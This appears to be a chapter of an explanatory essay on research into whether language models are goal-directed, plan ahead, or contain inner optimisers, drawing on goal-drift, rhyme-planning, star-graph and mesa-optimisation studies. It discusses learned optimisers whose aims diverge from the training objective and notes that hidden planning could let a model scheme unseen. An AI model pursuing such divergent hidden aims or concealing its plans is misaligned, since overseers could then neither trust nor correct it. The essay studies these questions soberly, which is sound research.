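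Model A: GD = (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.6

Model B: GD = (16 − 15) / (16 − 15) = 1

Model A builds taller towers, but Model B is more goal-directed, like a weak chess player doing her best.

The difficult part is finding out what a model could achieve. Everitt and colleagues broke each task into parts, tested the model on each part separately, and then ran 10,000 simulations of the whole task, assuming the model would do each part as well as it had in the separate tests. In the tower task, for example, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block. They then added errors of the size it had made to the true heights of all the blocks, and worked out which two blocks it would have picked.

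They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks at a time. Each measurement of a block included random noise, and the prompt explicitly allowed unlimited measurements.

| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | No model averaged 1 |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Several models reached 1 |
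| Plan and execute | Also build the towers, despite random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high, GPT-4 and GPT-4o lower |
| Combined | Also measure the blocks first | No model averaged 1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and they fell short by little enough that it could be chance. Most of the other models fell clearly short, often because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but did not take any more.

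Longer tasks also mean longer texts, which can make models less accurate. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single long text. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length wasn't the main problem. The ranking of the models was roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable.

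Everitt and colleagues also tried encouraging and discouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash in the information-gathering task. It did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

The score doesn't show why a model fell short, so laziness is only one possible explanation. The model's developers may have trained it to keep its answers brief, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. Or it may do what people in its training text usually do and measure something only once. The effect of the discouraging prompt is also ambiguous. A model would do worse if it had lost interest in the task, but also if it was writing the likely behaviour of someone who had just heard that the answer didn't matter.

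### A map inside the model

Poor results can also come from a mistaken picture of the situation. Someone who walks to a shop without knowing it has closed is still pursuing a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this by examining a model's internal vectors as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, text drawings of grids with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

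The model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a fixed preference such as heading right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In another grid, where two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, a learned association interfered with the goal in the prompt, much as likely wording interfered with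 the right answer when GPT-4 decoded ciphers.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's vectors to see how it represented the grid. The best type of probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It placed both the model's own position and the goal within two squares of the truth on average, even in the largest grids, but was poor at finding walls. The model's moves were the best ones on the map decoded by this probe 82.5% of the time. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

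That may be right, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The model can move in only four directions, and often two of them are equally good, so some of its mistakes will fit a wrong map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, at about 87% averaged over the grid sizes. If the decoded map were an accurate copy of what guided the model, we would expect the reverse. The researchers improved the fit by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes a move more likely to count as correct.

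More importantly, the researchers couldn't show that the representation of the goal caused the model's choices. Altering the vectors in a single layer, at the places where the probes had found the map, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and then only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. In Othello, by contrast, changing the network's representation of a disc changed its predictions. Also, a model asked only to describe the grid would presumably represent where the goal square is, so finding that information doesn't show that the model treats the square as a destination.

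### Goals over long tasks

A goal should also last. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave each a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then argued for a competing goal, such as profit, without ever ordering the model to change course. The researchers measured how far it drifted:

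drift = share of budget in goal-aligned stocks without pressure − share with pressure

If a model puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Models given a plain statement of the goal drifted by 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and by 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling them that it was their "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

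In a harder version, the models first had to make money for a while so that they could later reduce emissions, and then return to their original goal. The longer they had spent making money, the worse most of them were at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though in the hardest setting it often failed to sell the ones it already had.

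Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the money-making phase with a single token repeated to the same length, the models mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. Clearing the earlier conversation while keeping the investments also removed the trend. But when they filled the earlier conversation with examples of the model answering in meaningless strings, the models drifted more as the number of examples grew. They concluded that the models were probably continuing the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

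Next-token prediction encourages models to continue patterns, and induction heads do this in a very simple form. A model that keeps buying profitable stocks because it has bought them 30 times is like the rat that keeps pressing the lever. Steady behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a goal, because, as Arike and colleagues point out, a model can resist pressure for a long time just by repeating its first few decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability to switch back is much better evidence, because it required breaking the pattern.

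### What prediction alone supplies

The models in all three studies had been through post-training, and all the goals came from the prompt. Everitt et al. and Arike et al. both say they didn't test for goals a model might have acquired in training. Their results therefore can't show what next-token prediction contributes by itself, or whether any of these models has aims that nobody gave it.

Running the same tests on a base model would be complicated, because it treats an instruction as the beginning of a text to continue. Careful measurements are a likely continuation if the text describes a careful engineer, but not if it describes a bored one. The model's score would therefore partly reflect the character in the prompt.

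The taxi models trained on routes through Manhattan come closer to a clean test because they were trained only on next-token prediction. Vafa and colleagues found that the model trained on random walks could find other routes when detours pushed it off course, and Beckmann and colleagues found that its representation of the destination's direction helped cause its choices. The shortest-route model's failure after detours is harder to interpret, because its map may have been too poor for it to recover even if it was pursuing the destination.

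Prediction training can therefore produce goal-directed behaviour in a narrow sense, at least in a small artificial world. But the taxi's destination was part of the model's prompt, and every route in the training data ended at the stated destination, so heading there was the best prediction. To have a goal of its own, the model would have to push consistently towards the same outcome whatever the text was about, even when the prompt didn't mention that outcome.

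## Does a next-word predictor plan ahead?

Planning means representing a later word in advance and letting it shape the words that lead up to it. Even though a transformer is trained only to predict the next token, training can reward it for preparing for later ones, because it reuses its earlier computations when it makes later predictions.

### How later words train earlier computations

The loss on a text is the sum of the losses at all its positions, and a computation at position i can affect the loss there and at every position after it. Gradient descent adds up all these effects:

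gradient from position i = ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ/∂θᵢ

Here ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i. The first term favours computations that help predict the next token. The others favour computations that help predict later tokens, even if they are useless for predicting the next one.

During training, the loss on later words can reward the model for computing information at an early position that later positions can use. It never rewards choosing a word that makes the rest of the text easier to predict, because the model is always fed the real text, whatever it predicted.

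Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much models plan ahead. In the text "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", a network might compute at "Athens" that people there speak Greek, which doesn't help to predict the full stop but will help to predict "Greek" after "fluent". Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. Or the network might represent Athens as a Greek city only because "Greece" often follows it directly, and later positions then use that representation. Wu and colleagues call this breadcrumbs.

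To separate the two explanations, they trained networks with only the first term of the gradient. These "myopic" networks could still read their earlier vectors, but training no longer favoured computing anything there for later use. If they predicted as well as ordinary networks, breadcrumbs would be enough to explain the ordinary networks' performance.

Wu and colleagues first built a task that required preparation. A small network received a series of random numbers and usually had only to repeat the current one. Occasionally it had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and give the sum, which was too much to calculate in one go. When sums were required 1% of the time, any given number had a less than 10% chance of being needed for one. The ordinary network still calculated the function for each number as it arrived, and its loss was 0.096. The myopic network's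 loss was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

Pre-caching mattered much less on ordinary text. A network with the smallest GPT-2's architecture reached a loss of 3.28 nats with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Pre-caching accounted for only about 6% of the improvement from using context, and breadcrumbs could account for the rest. The texts were only 64 tokens long, which left little room for long-range pre-caching.

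Wu and colleagues used models from the openly available Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. However, they started with fully trained models and continued training them in the ordinary or the myopic way. Some of the gap may therefore have come from undoing what the models had already learned, and larger models may have had more to undo.

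### A rhyme chosen in advance

A network can compute something for later use without planning. When it processes the word "Athens", for example, it could compute that people there speak Greek without representing any particular future sentence. Rhyming verse is a better test of planning, because the rhyming word comes last but the rest of the line has to lead up to it.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written most of this line without planning the ending and picked a rhyme only at the last word, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first.

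The researchers used an auxiliary network to break the model's internal vectors into features, which are directions that each correspond as closely as possible to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, because the original "like a starving" suited "rabbit" but not "habit". When the researchers inserted a feature for an unrelated word such as "green", the model ended the line with that word even though it didn't rhyme.

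This is strong evidence that the model represented the last word early and used it to write the line. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that it comes from a few examples from one model, which outsiders can't examine in the same way because Anthropic hasn't released its weights. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether prediction alone would have produced the same behaviour.

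### Planning or improvising

To look for planning in other models, researchers needed a definition that they could check. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed two conditions for a feature that is active before a given word appears:

1. The feature encodes the later word, meaning that the word is among those whose probability the feature raises most.
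2. Suppressing the feature at that early point changes the next token and at least one token on the way to the later word, and the later word no longer appears.

If a feature meets the first condition but matters only immediately before the later word, the model is improvising. Nainani and colleagues left a case undecided if that word was already in the prompt or if suppressing the feature made the model write nonsense.

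They gave the carrot line to the post-trained version of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes well, but no feature met both conditions. Some features responded to the sounds in "grab it" and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to". Together they produced "habit" only at the last step, so a good rhyme doesn't prove that a model planned it.

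The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote computer code. Nainani and colleagues took 60 problems that it could solve from a standard set of short programming problems. They classified its solutions to 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and couldn't classify the rest. In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. The usual Python solution ends with "x[1]", because Python counts from zero. A feature for "1" was active eight tokens before the "1" appeared, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

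This may not have been a decision about how to write the program. The earliest of the features responsible appeared at the word "sorted" in the network's first layer, after very little processing, so it may have been a learned association between sorting and "1". Requiring the feature to change the words in between makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since an association can influence several words too.

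Gemma-2-2B also exists as a base model, so Nainani and colleagues could check whether planning depended on post-training. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. The post-trained version solved them all, but this means little because the researchers had chosen only problems it could solve. The base model's internal features are more informative. On one problem that required a formula, it had a feature for the "2" in the correct formula and another for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong one, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, it wrote the correct one.

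So next-token training had already produced some planning by this definition, and post-training seems to have helped the model pick the right plan. This evidence comes from only a few programming problems in one small model.

### Does planning grow with size?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a simpler example. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "a" or "an" before "accountant". Choosing "an" correctly requires some idea of the word after it.

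All five Qwen-3 models tested, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were good at choosing "a", the more common article. The two smallest always chose it, even when "an" was right, and only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. In the largest model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the article and raised the probability of "an". Suppressing such features made the model worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them where a model had chosen wrongly made it much better.

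In a similar test, the models had to choose between "is" and "are" before saying how many dogs remained. Some of the smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, and that representation leads it to produce the word. In backward planning, the model adapts the earlier words to lead up to it. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin early, but it doesn't need Austin to predict "is". Being able to read a later token from a model's vectors isn't enough to show planning either. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, anyone can work out the next few numbers, but counting doesn't require a plan.

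In couplets, the Qwen models mostly planned forward only. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the new second lines didn't lead up to that rhyme any better than the originals did. Near the end of a line, the larger models apparently detected that it was about to finish, retrieved the sound from the end of the first line, and produced a word that fit. In a minority of cases, features for a particular word did shape a short phrase such as "in the night".

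Maar and colleagues reached a conclusion more favorable to planning after studying 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. They calculated the average difference between a model's vectors for first lines with one rhyme and those with another, then added that difference at a single token near the end of a first line. In Gemma 2 9B, this changed a second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", altering both the rhyme and the words before it.

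Maar and colleagues also took second lines the models had written without interference, removed the last word, and had the models predict it without seeing the first line. All the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Some of this could come from the subject matter, since a line about darkness is likely to end in "night" whatever the first line was. But they concluded that planning is universal in these models from 1 billion parameters up.

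That conclusion depends partly on where a researcher intervenes. Altering a vector at the last word of the first line is a little like changing the word itself. The model then writes a second line to go with a different word. This shows that the word influences the whole second line, but not that the model has already chosen a rhyme.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) therefore compared that last word with the line break after it. They tested more than ten models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the larger models' vectors at the line break, on average eight tokens before it appeared. But in ordinary prose, the same kind of probe predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on token frequency.

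Ma and Rui then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines then ended with the other couplet's rhyme. Much of the effect came through five attention heads that carry information from the last word of the first line to the line break. In all the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the vector had almost no effect. These models kept using the rhyming word itself, although a probe could also find the rhyme at the line break.

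Model size alone doesn't explain these results. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B but doesn't use the line break in this way. The Gemma result, which comes from only five pairs of prompts, shows where the model stores the rhyme sound, but not that it has chosen a particular word or built the line around it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done. Across these results, models often carry forward information about what must come later, but using it to shape the words in between is rarer and harder.

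### How far ahead, and how steadily

Features and probes require a researcher to decide in advance which later word to look for. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided this by measuring how much a model's state before it answers has in common with its states later on. They trained a second network to compress each group of vectors into one of a limited number of codes, and then calculated the mutual information between the codes:

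I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together. The result is zero if knowing one code doesn't help you guess the other. It is 1 bit if there are two equally common codes and one always determines the other.

When only nearby words mattered, as in a simple artificial grammar, the models' early states were mostly related to the next token. When the task required looking further ahead, those states also contained information about later tokens. The models' states also contained information about correct answers that the models didn't go on to give, so they weren't limited to one continuation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. It can't show that a model uses the information, and a state may share information with later ones only because both reflect the same prompt.

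Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, studied how planning changes as a model writes. They asked two post-trained models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to list 60 guesses at the heights of random people in the UK, then tried to predict later guesses from the models' earlier vectors. The predictions were good for the next few tokens and much worse further ahead, but they improved as the list grew. Towards the end, the vectors from eight tokens earlier accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model's guesses and close to 100% in the other's.

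Their explanation is that a prompt written by a person differs from the text a model would write, so the model's predictions are uncertain at first. As the model adds its own text, the context becomes more familiar and its plan becomes more stable. In a second experiment, they gave the models 64 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and asked for more. When the true average was 10, the first number Llama-3.1-8B produced averaged −1.9, but it averaged 9.4 when the 64 numbers were ones the model had generated itself.

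The second experiment supports the idea that the first steps after an unfamiliar prompt can be biased. The first experiment is weaker evidence of planning because the researchers had the models always choose the most probable token, so the lists may have fallen into a repeating pattern. That would make them easy to predict several numbers ahead, as 0, 2, 4, 6 is.

### A path that models failed to find

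According to a familiar argument, next-token predictors must be bad at long plans because their mistakes add up. If a model has a 1% chance of error on each token, it has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) consider this a problem with carrying out a plan. The model may still predict the right next step nearly every time, and a program that checks its work might correct its mistakes. They looked for a more serious failure, in which next-token training doesn't teach the model the right step for a task at all.

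Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several separate paths leading out from a central point. Here is a small one with three paths:

7 → 12 → 40 → 3

7 → 25 → 8 → 61

7 → 33 → 19 → 54

The model receives these paths as individual links in random order (8→61, 7→33, 12→40 and so on), followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 61. It must write the path from the start to the goal, which is 7, 25, 8, 61.

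The easy way to solve this is to begin at the goal. Only 8 leads to 61, only 25 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 25, so the first step from 7 must be to 25. A model that writes the path forwards has to work all this out before its first step. But during training it sees the correct path so far at every point, and this makes the later steps much easier:

| Correct path so far | Next number | Easiest way to predict it |
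|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25 | Trace the path back from 61 |
| 7, 25 | 8 | Find the link that starts with 25 |
| 7, 25, 8 | 61 | Find the link that starts with 8 |

In the last two rows, the model only has to find the latest number in the list of links and copy the number after it, much as an induction head does. It doesn't need the goal to do this. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintentional cues.

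The shortcut also makes the first step harder to learn. Once the model can predict the later numbers, its errors on them contribute almost no gradient to earlier computations. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) also describes this lack of training signal for the early decision. The model must then learn to trace the whole path back using only its errors on one number, and getting part of the procedure right doesn't help. With ten possible operations at each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations would reliably give the right answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

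They trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained version of GPT-2, and Mamba, a network with a different design. Each learned from 200,000 graphs of the same shape with different numbers. The models learned to answer the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they did no better than picking a path at random. With d paths, their accuracy was about 1/d:

- 50% with two paths
- 20% with five
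- 10% with ten

To check that the shortcut was responsible, the researchers gave the models a randomly chosen first step. The models then nearly always followed the path from that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Two changes to the training helped. When the researchers had the models write the path backwards from the goal, each number followed from the one before, and even models trained from scratch could solve the task because there was no difficult first step. The researchers also hid the correct path during training and had the models predict every number on it from the graph alone. This is a form of multi-token training, in which a model must predict several future tokens from the same point. It made the shortcut impossible, and on some of the easier graphs the models learned to solve new examples, generally getting the numbers nearest the goal right first. In most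 cases, though, the task became so hard that the models couldn't learn even the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that this remedy didn't work consistently. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' comparison, multi-token training made models only modestly less focused on the next token.

The star graph shows that next-token training can fail to find a solution even with enough data and a network capable of solving the task. It also limits what we can infer from the gradients that flow back from later tokens, because they train the model to prepare for those tokens only while it still needs the preparation to predict them.

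Such training can sometimes teach a model to choose its first step with a distant goal in mind. The taxi model trained on shortest routes through Manhattan nearly always did this. But the map was the same in every example, so the model could gradually learn which way to go, whereas every star graph was new. A model may also avoid the problem by writing out the intermediate steps before it answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that this can make otherwise unlearnable tasks learnable, and that their task provides no such steps before the first move.

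Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that ordinary writing has the same problem. A novelist may decide on a character's past first, because it will resolve the conflict, but open the book with the conflict. A model that sees both the conflict and the past can predict the resolution fairly easily, without learning that the novelist planned all three together. It might then write stories with arbitrary conflicts and forced endings. This plausibly explains some machine-written fiction, but they didn't test it.

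### Does planning a sentence imply an aim?

A sceptic can accept all the evidence for planning and still deny that it shows a model wants anything. Poets often choose a rhyme first and then write a line that leads to it. A model that guesses the rhyme early can better predict the rest of the poet's line, just as guessing "accountant" helps it predict "an". On this view, planning is another way to lower the loss, like counting the characters in a line.

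Hanna and Ameisen's explanation of their results fits this view. They suggest that models learn to plan in one kind of case at a time, when planning lowers the loss enough and simpler methods no longer help. This would explain why the Qwen models could plan for "an" but hardly for couplets, and why the two abilities used different mechanisms. They also suggest that training on the correct text reduces the pressure to plan. A model that fails to predict "an" is still given "an" as the next word, and can then predict "accountant" without having planned for it.

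But when a model writes its own text, representing a word in advance helps cause the model to write it, so the model is no longer anticipating someone else's plan. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude 3.5 Haiku found another way to complete the rhyme, somewhat as a chess player might respond to a blocked attack. That is some evidence of goal-directed behaviour, though the goal is only to make the couplet rhyme. The result with "green" is evidence against such behaviour, because the model ended the line with the inserted word and lost the rhyme.

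In all these experiments, the prompt determined what the model planned for, whether a rhyme, a working program or the right grammatical article. None tested whether the model would choose words to achieve something beyond the text, such as persuading a reader. Planning would make a model with such an aim more capable, and Hanna and Ameisen think it deserves monitoring because a model could use it to scheme without writing its plans down. They found little complex planning in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the planning they found was about which words to write.

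## Can prediction training create an optimiser inside the model?

A model that picks a rhyme in advance might be applying a learned rule about couplets, or it might be comparing several possible endings and choosing the one that scores best by some standard. The second process is optimisation, and a system that does it has something like an aim, because the standard determines what it chooses.

Four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) examined when training would produce a network that is itself an optimiser. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on a criterion represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

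Gradient descent fits the definition, since it searches for weights that give a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser. If the network it produces also runs a search, they call that network a mesa-optimiser, after a Greek word for "below". A plainer name is inner optimiser, though the term refers to the network itself, not to a small agent inside it.

### What would favour an inner optimiser

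A few fixed rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so training has no reason to build a search for it. Chess has far too many positions for that. Training has to spread its effort over every kind of situation, while a network that searches can concentrate on the one in front of it. Hubinger and colleagues express this in a simple model:

optimisation per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

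P is the total optimisation that training can supply, and N is the number of kinds of situation that need different behaviour. The network does an amount x of search each time it runs, and f(x) is the optimisation needed to build a network that can do that much. P, x and f(x) are measured in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining options.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training can supply 1,000 bits, and that building a network able to do 5 bits of search uses 200 of them. The bits from training are divided equally among the kinds of situation the network faces. With ten kinds, search lowers the total for each from 100 bits to 85 (80 from training plus 5 from search). With a thousand kinds, it raises the total for each from 1 bit to 5.8.

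Text from the web is extremely varied, which favours search in language models. Any pressure towards simple networks also favours search, because a short procedure that solves any maze can take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. The people who write the text often pursue goals, and a network that learns to reason about those goals might be able to reuse the same machinery for its own search.

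Other conditions make an inner optimiser less likely. Search takes many steps, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers to produce each token, although it can get more steps by writing out its reasoning and reading it back. Gradient descent also improves a network gradually, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. Transformers' failure to learn to trace a path back from the goal in the star graphs seems to be an example.

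Hubinger and colleagues were thinking mainly of reinforcement learning, and they offered these points as theory. They were certain that the systems of 2019 didn't produce dangerous inner optimisers.

### Why its criterion could differ from the loss

Training selects a network based on its outputs, whatever criterion the network uses to produce them. Suppose a network is trained to find the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. A network that goes to doors and a network that goes to red things would get the same score. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the second network would go to the chair. It may be just as good at finding its way as the first, but with a different goal.

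Evolution, to which Alexander compared training, is also the standard example of such a mismatch. Plants only follow the fixed responses that evolution favoured, but people can make plans, and few plan to spread their genes as widely as possible. They want food, company and freedom from pain. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that aims like these take much less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about reproducing, for example, would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of having children twenty years later.

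The main criticism of the analogy is that evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets every weight in a network directly. DNA can carry only limited information about the brain, so evolution favours compact, general procedures such as search. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out this difference themselves and wrote that they didn't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

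Early humans also differed from language models in what they could observe. They could not learn about genes from anything they saw or heard, so they could hardly have aimed to spread them. A language model's input consists of tokens, which are also what it learns to predict, so it has less need of an indirect substitute goal. Evolution shows that one optimiser can produce another with different aims, but not how often that happens or whether it would happen in a network that learns to predict text.

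### Fitting a line in one step

The clearest evidence of optimisation inside a transformer comes from in-context learning, the model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights.

Suppose that a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and that the model must predict the number that goes with 3. One method is to fit a line through zero, y = wx, by gradient descent. Half the sum of the squared errors is

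L(w) = ½ [(w × 1 − 2)² + (w × 2 − 4)²]

and its gradient is

dL/dw = (w − 2) × 1 + (2w − 4) × 2 = 5w − 10

Starting from w = 0, the gradient is −10. One step of size 0.2 gives

w = 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2

so the prediction at 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

An attention head can get the same answer without computing w. It compares the current position with each earlier one, multiplies each result by a value stored at the earlier position, and adds everything up. In ordinary attention the comparisons also go through a softmax. Linear attention leaves that out. If the comparison is the product of the two inputs and the stored value is the output from the pair, the head computes

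0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

This is the same sum in a different order. It works for any set of pairs, because one step from zero always gives a slope equal to the step size times the sum of y × x.

The step size of 0.2 gives exactly the right slope for these two pairs, but not for every prompt. With (2, 4) and (3, 6), which lie on the same line, one step of 0.2 gives a slope of 5.2 instead of 2. A layer with fixed weights has to use a step size that works reasonably well on average.

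### What training finds

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that one layer of linear attention can carry out a step of gradient descent for inputs of any length. They worked out the necessary weights by hand. To see whether training would find the same weights, they trained a one-layer network on problems that each used a new random linear rule, with ten examples of the rule in the prompt.

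The trained network's predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the hand-made ones, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights did equally well. The trained and hand-made networks got worse in the same way on numbers larger than those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for data of this kind, a one-layer network with the lowest possible loss carries out one gradient step.

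Networks with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also adjusts the inputs between steps. When von Oswald and colleagues added feed-forward networks, the models could fit both straight lines and curves such as sine waves.

All these experiments trained networks to learn from examples, so it is less surprising that they learned to do it. Many of the same researchers therefore tried ordinary sequence prediction. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers only to predict the next item in artificial sequences, in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. Each item was a list of numbers that followed from the previous one by a hidden rule.

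The early layers learned to combine each item with the one before it, giving later layers the input-output pairs needed to fit a rule. Probes could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current item's position. The researchers concluded that later layers then fitted a rule to these pairs by a gradient-based method. This learning procedure, which arose from prediction training without anyone designing it, also allowed the models to learn other tasks from examples in the prompt.

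Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, looked for a proof that training leads to this result. They considered one layer of linear attention and sequences in which a fixed rule turns each vector into the next. Whether the layer learned to carry out a gradient step depended on the first vector of each sequence:

| First vector | What training produces |
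|---|---|
| Each number drawn independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero | One gradient step from zero, but the predictions average a fifth of the true values |
| All zeros except for one number, which is c or −c | One gradient step from zero, with correct predictions when the sequences are long |
| Always all ones | Something other than ordinary gradient descent |

The proof of the gradient step also covers other distributions, as long as the numbers are independent, identically distributed and zero on average, without overly extreme values. The network's initial weights also had to have a special form, though simulations with random initial weights gave similar results.

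The factor of one fifth comes from the fixed step size. A sequence that starts with large numbers needs a small step, and errors on it add most to the loss, so training settles on a step that is too small for most other sequences. In the second case, the non-zero number always has the same size, so one step size suits every sequence. In simulations where the first vector was all ones, the network appeared to use a modified gradient step that treats some directions differently from others. So prediction training can produce an optimiser that performs poorly, even with very simple data. Zheng and colleagues expect deeper networks to do better.

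### Do large language models work this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubted that these results apply to models trained on ordinary text, because the earlier experiments had trained networks specifically to learn from examples. The 2023 experiments on sequences partly address this objection, but those sequences were still much simpler than text.

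The hand-made weights are also very different from those of a real language model. For a model with vectors as long as LLaMA-7B's, more than 99.99% of the numbers in two of the weight matrices would have to be zero. In the real LLaMA-7B, far fewer are even close to zero. Another model, GPT-J, stayed about equally good at learning from examples while its weights kept changing during a stretch of training, so this ability can't have depended on one exact set of weights.

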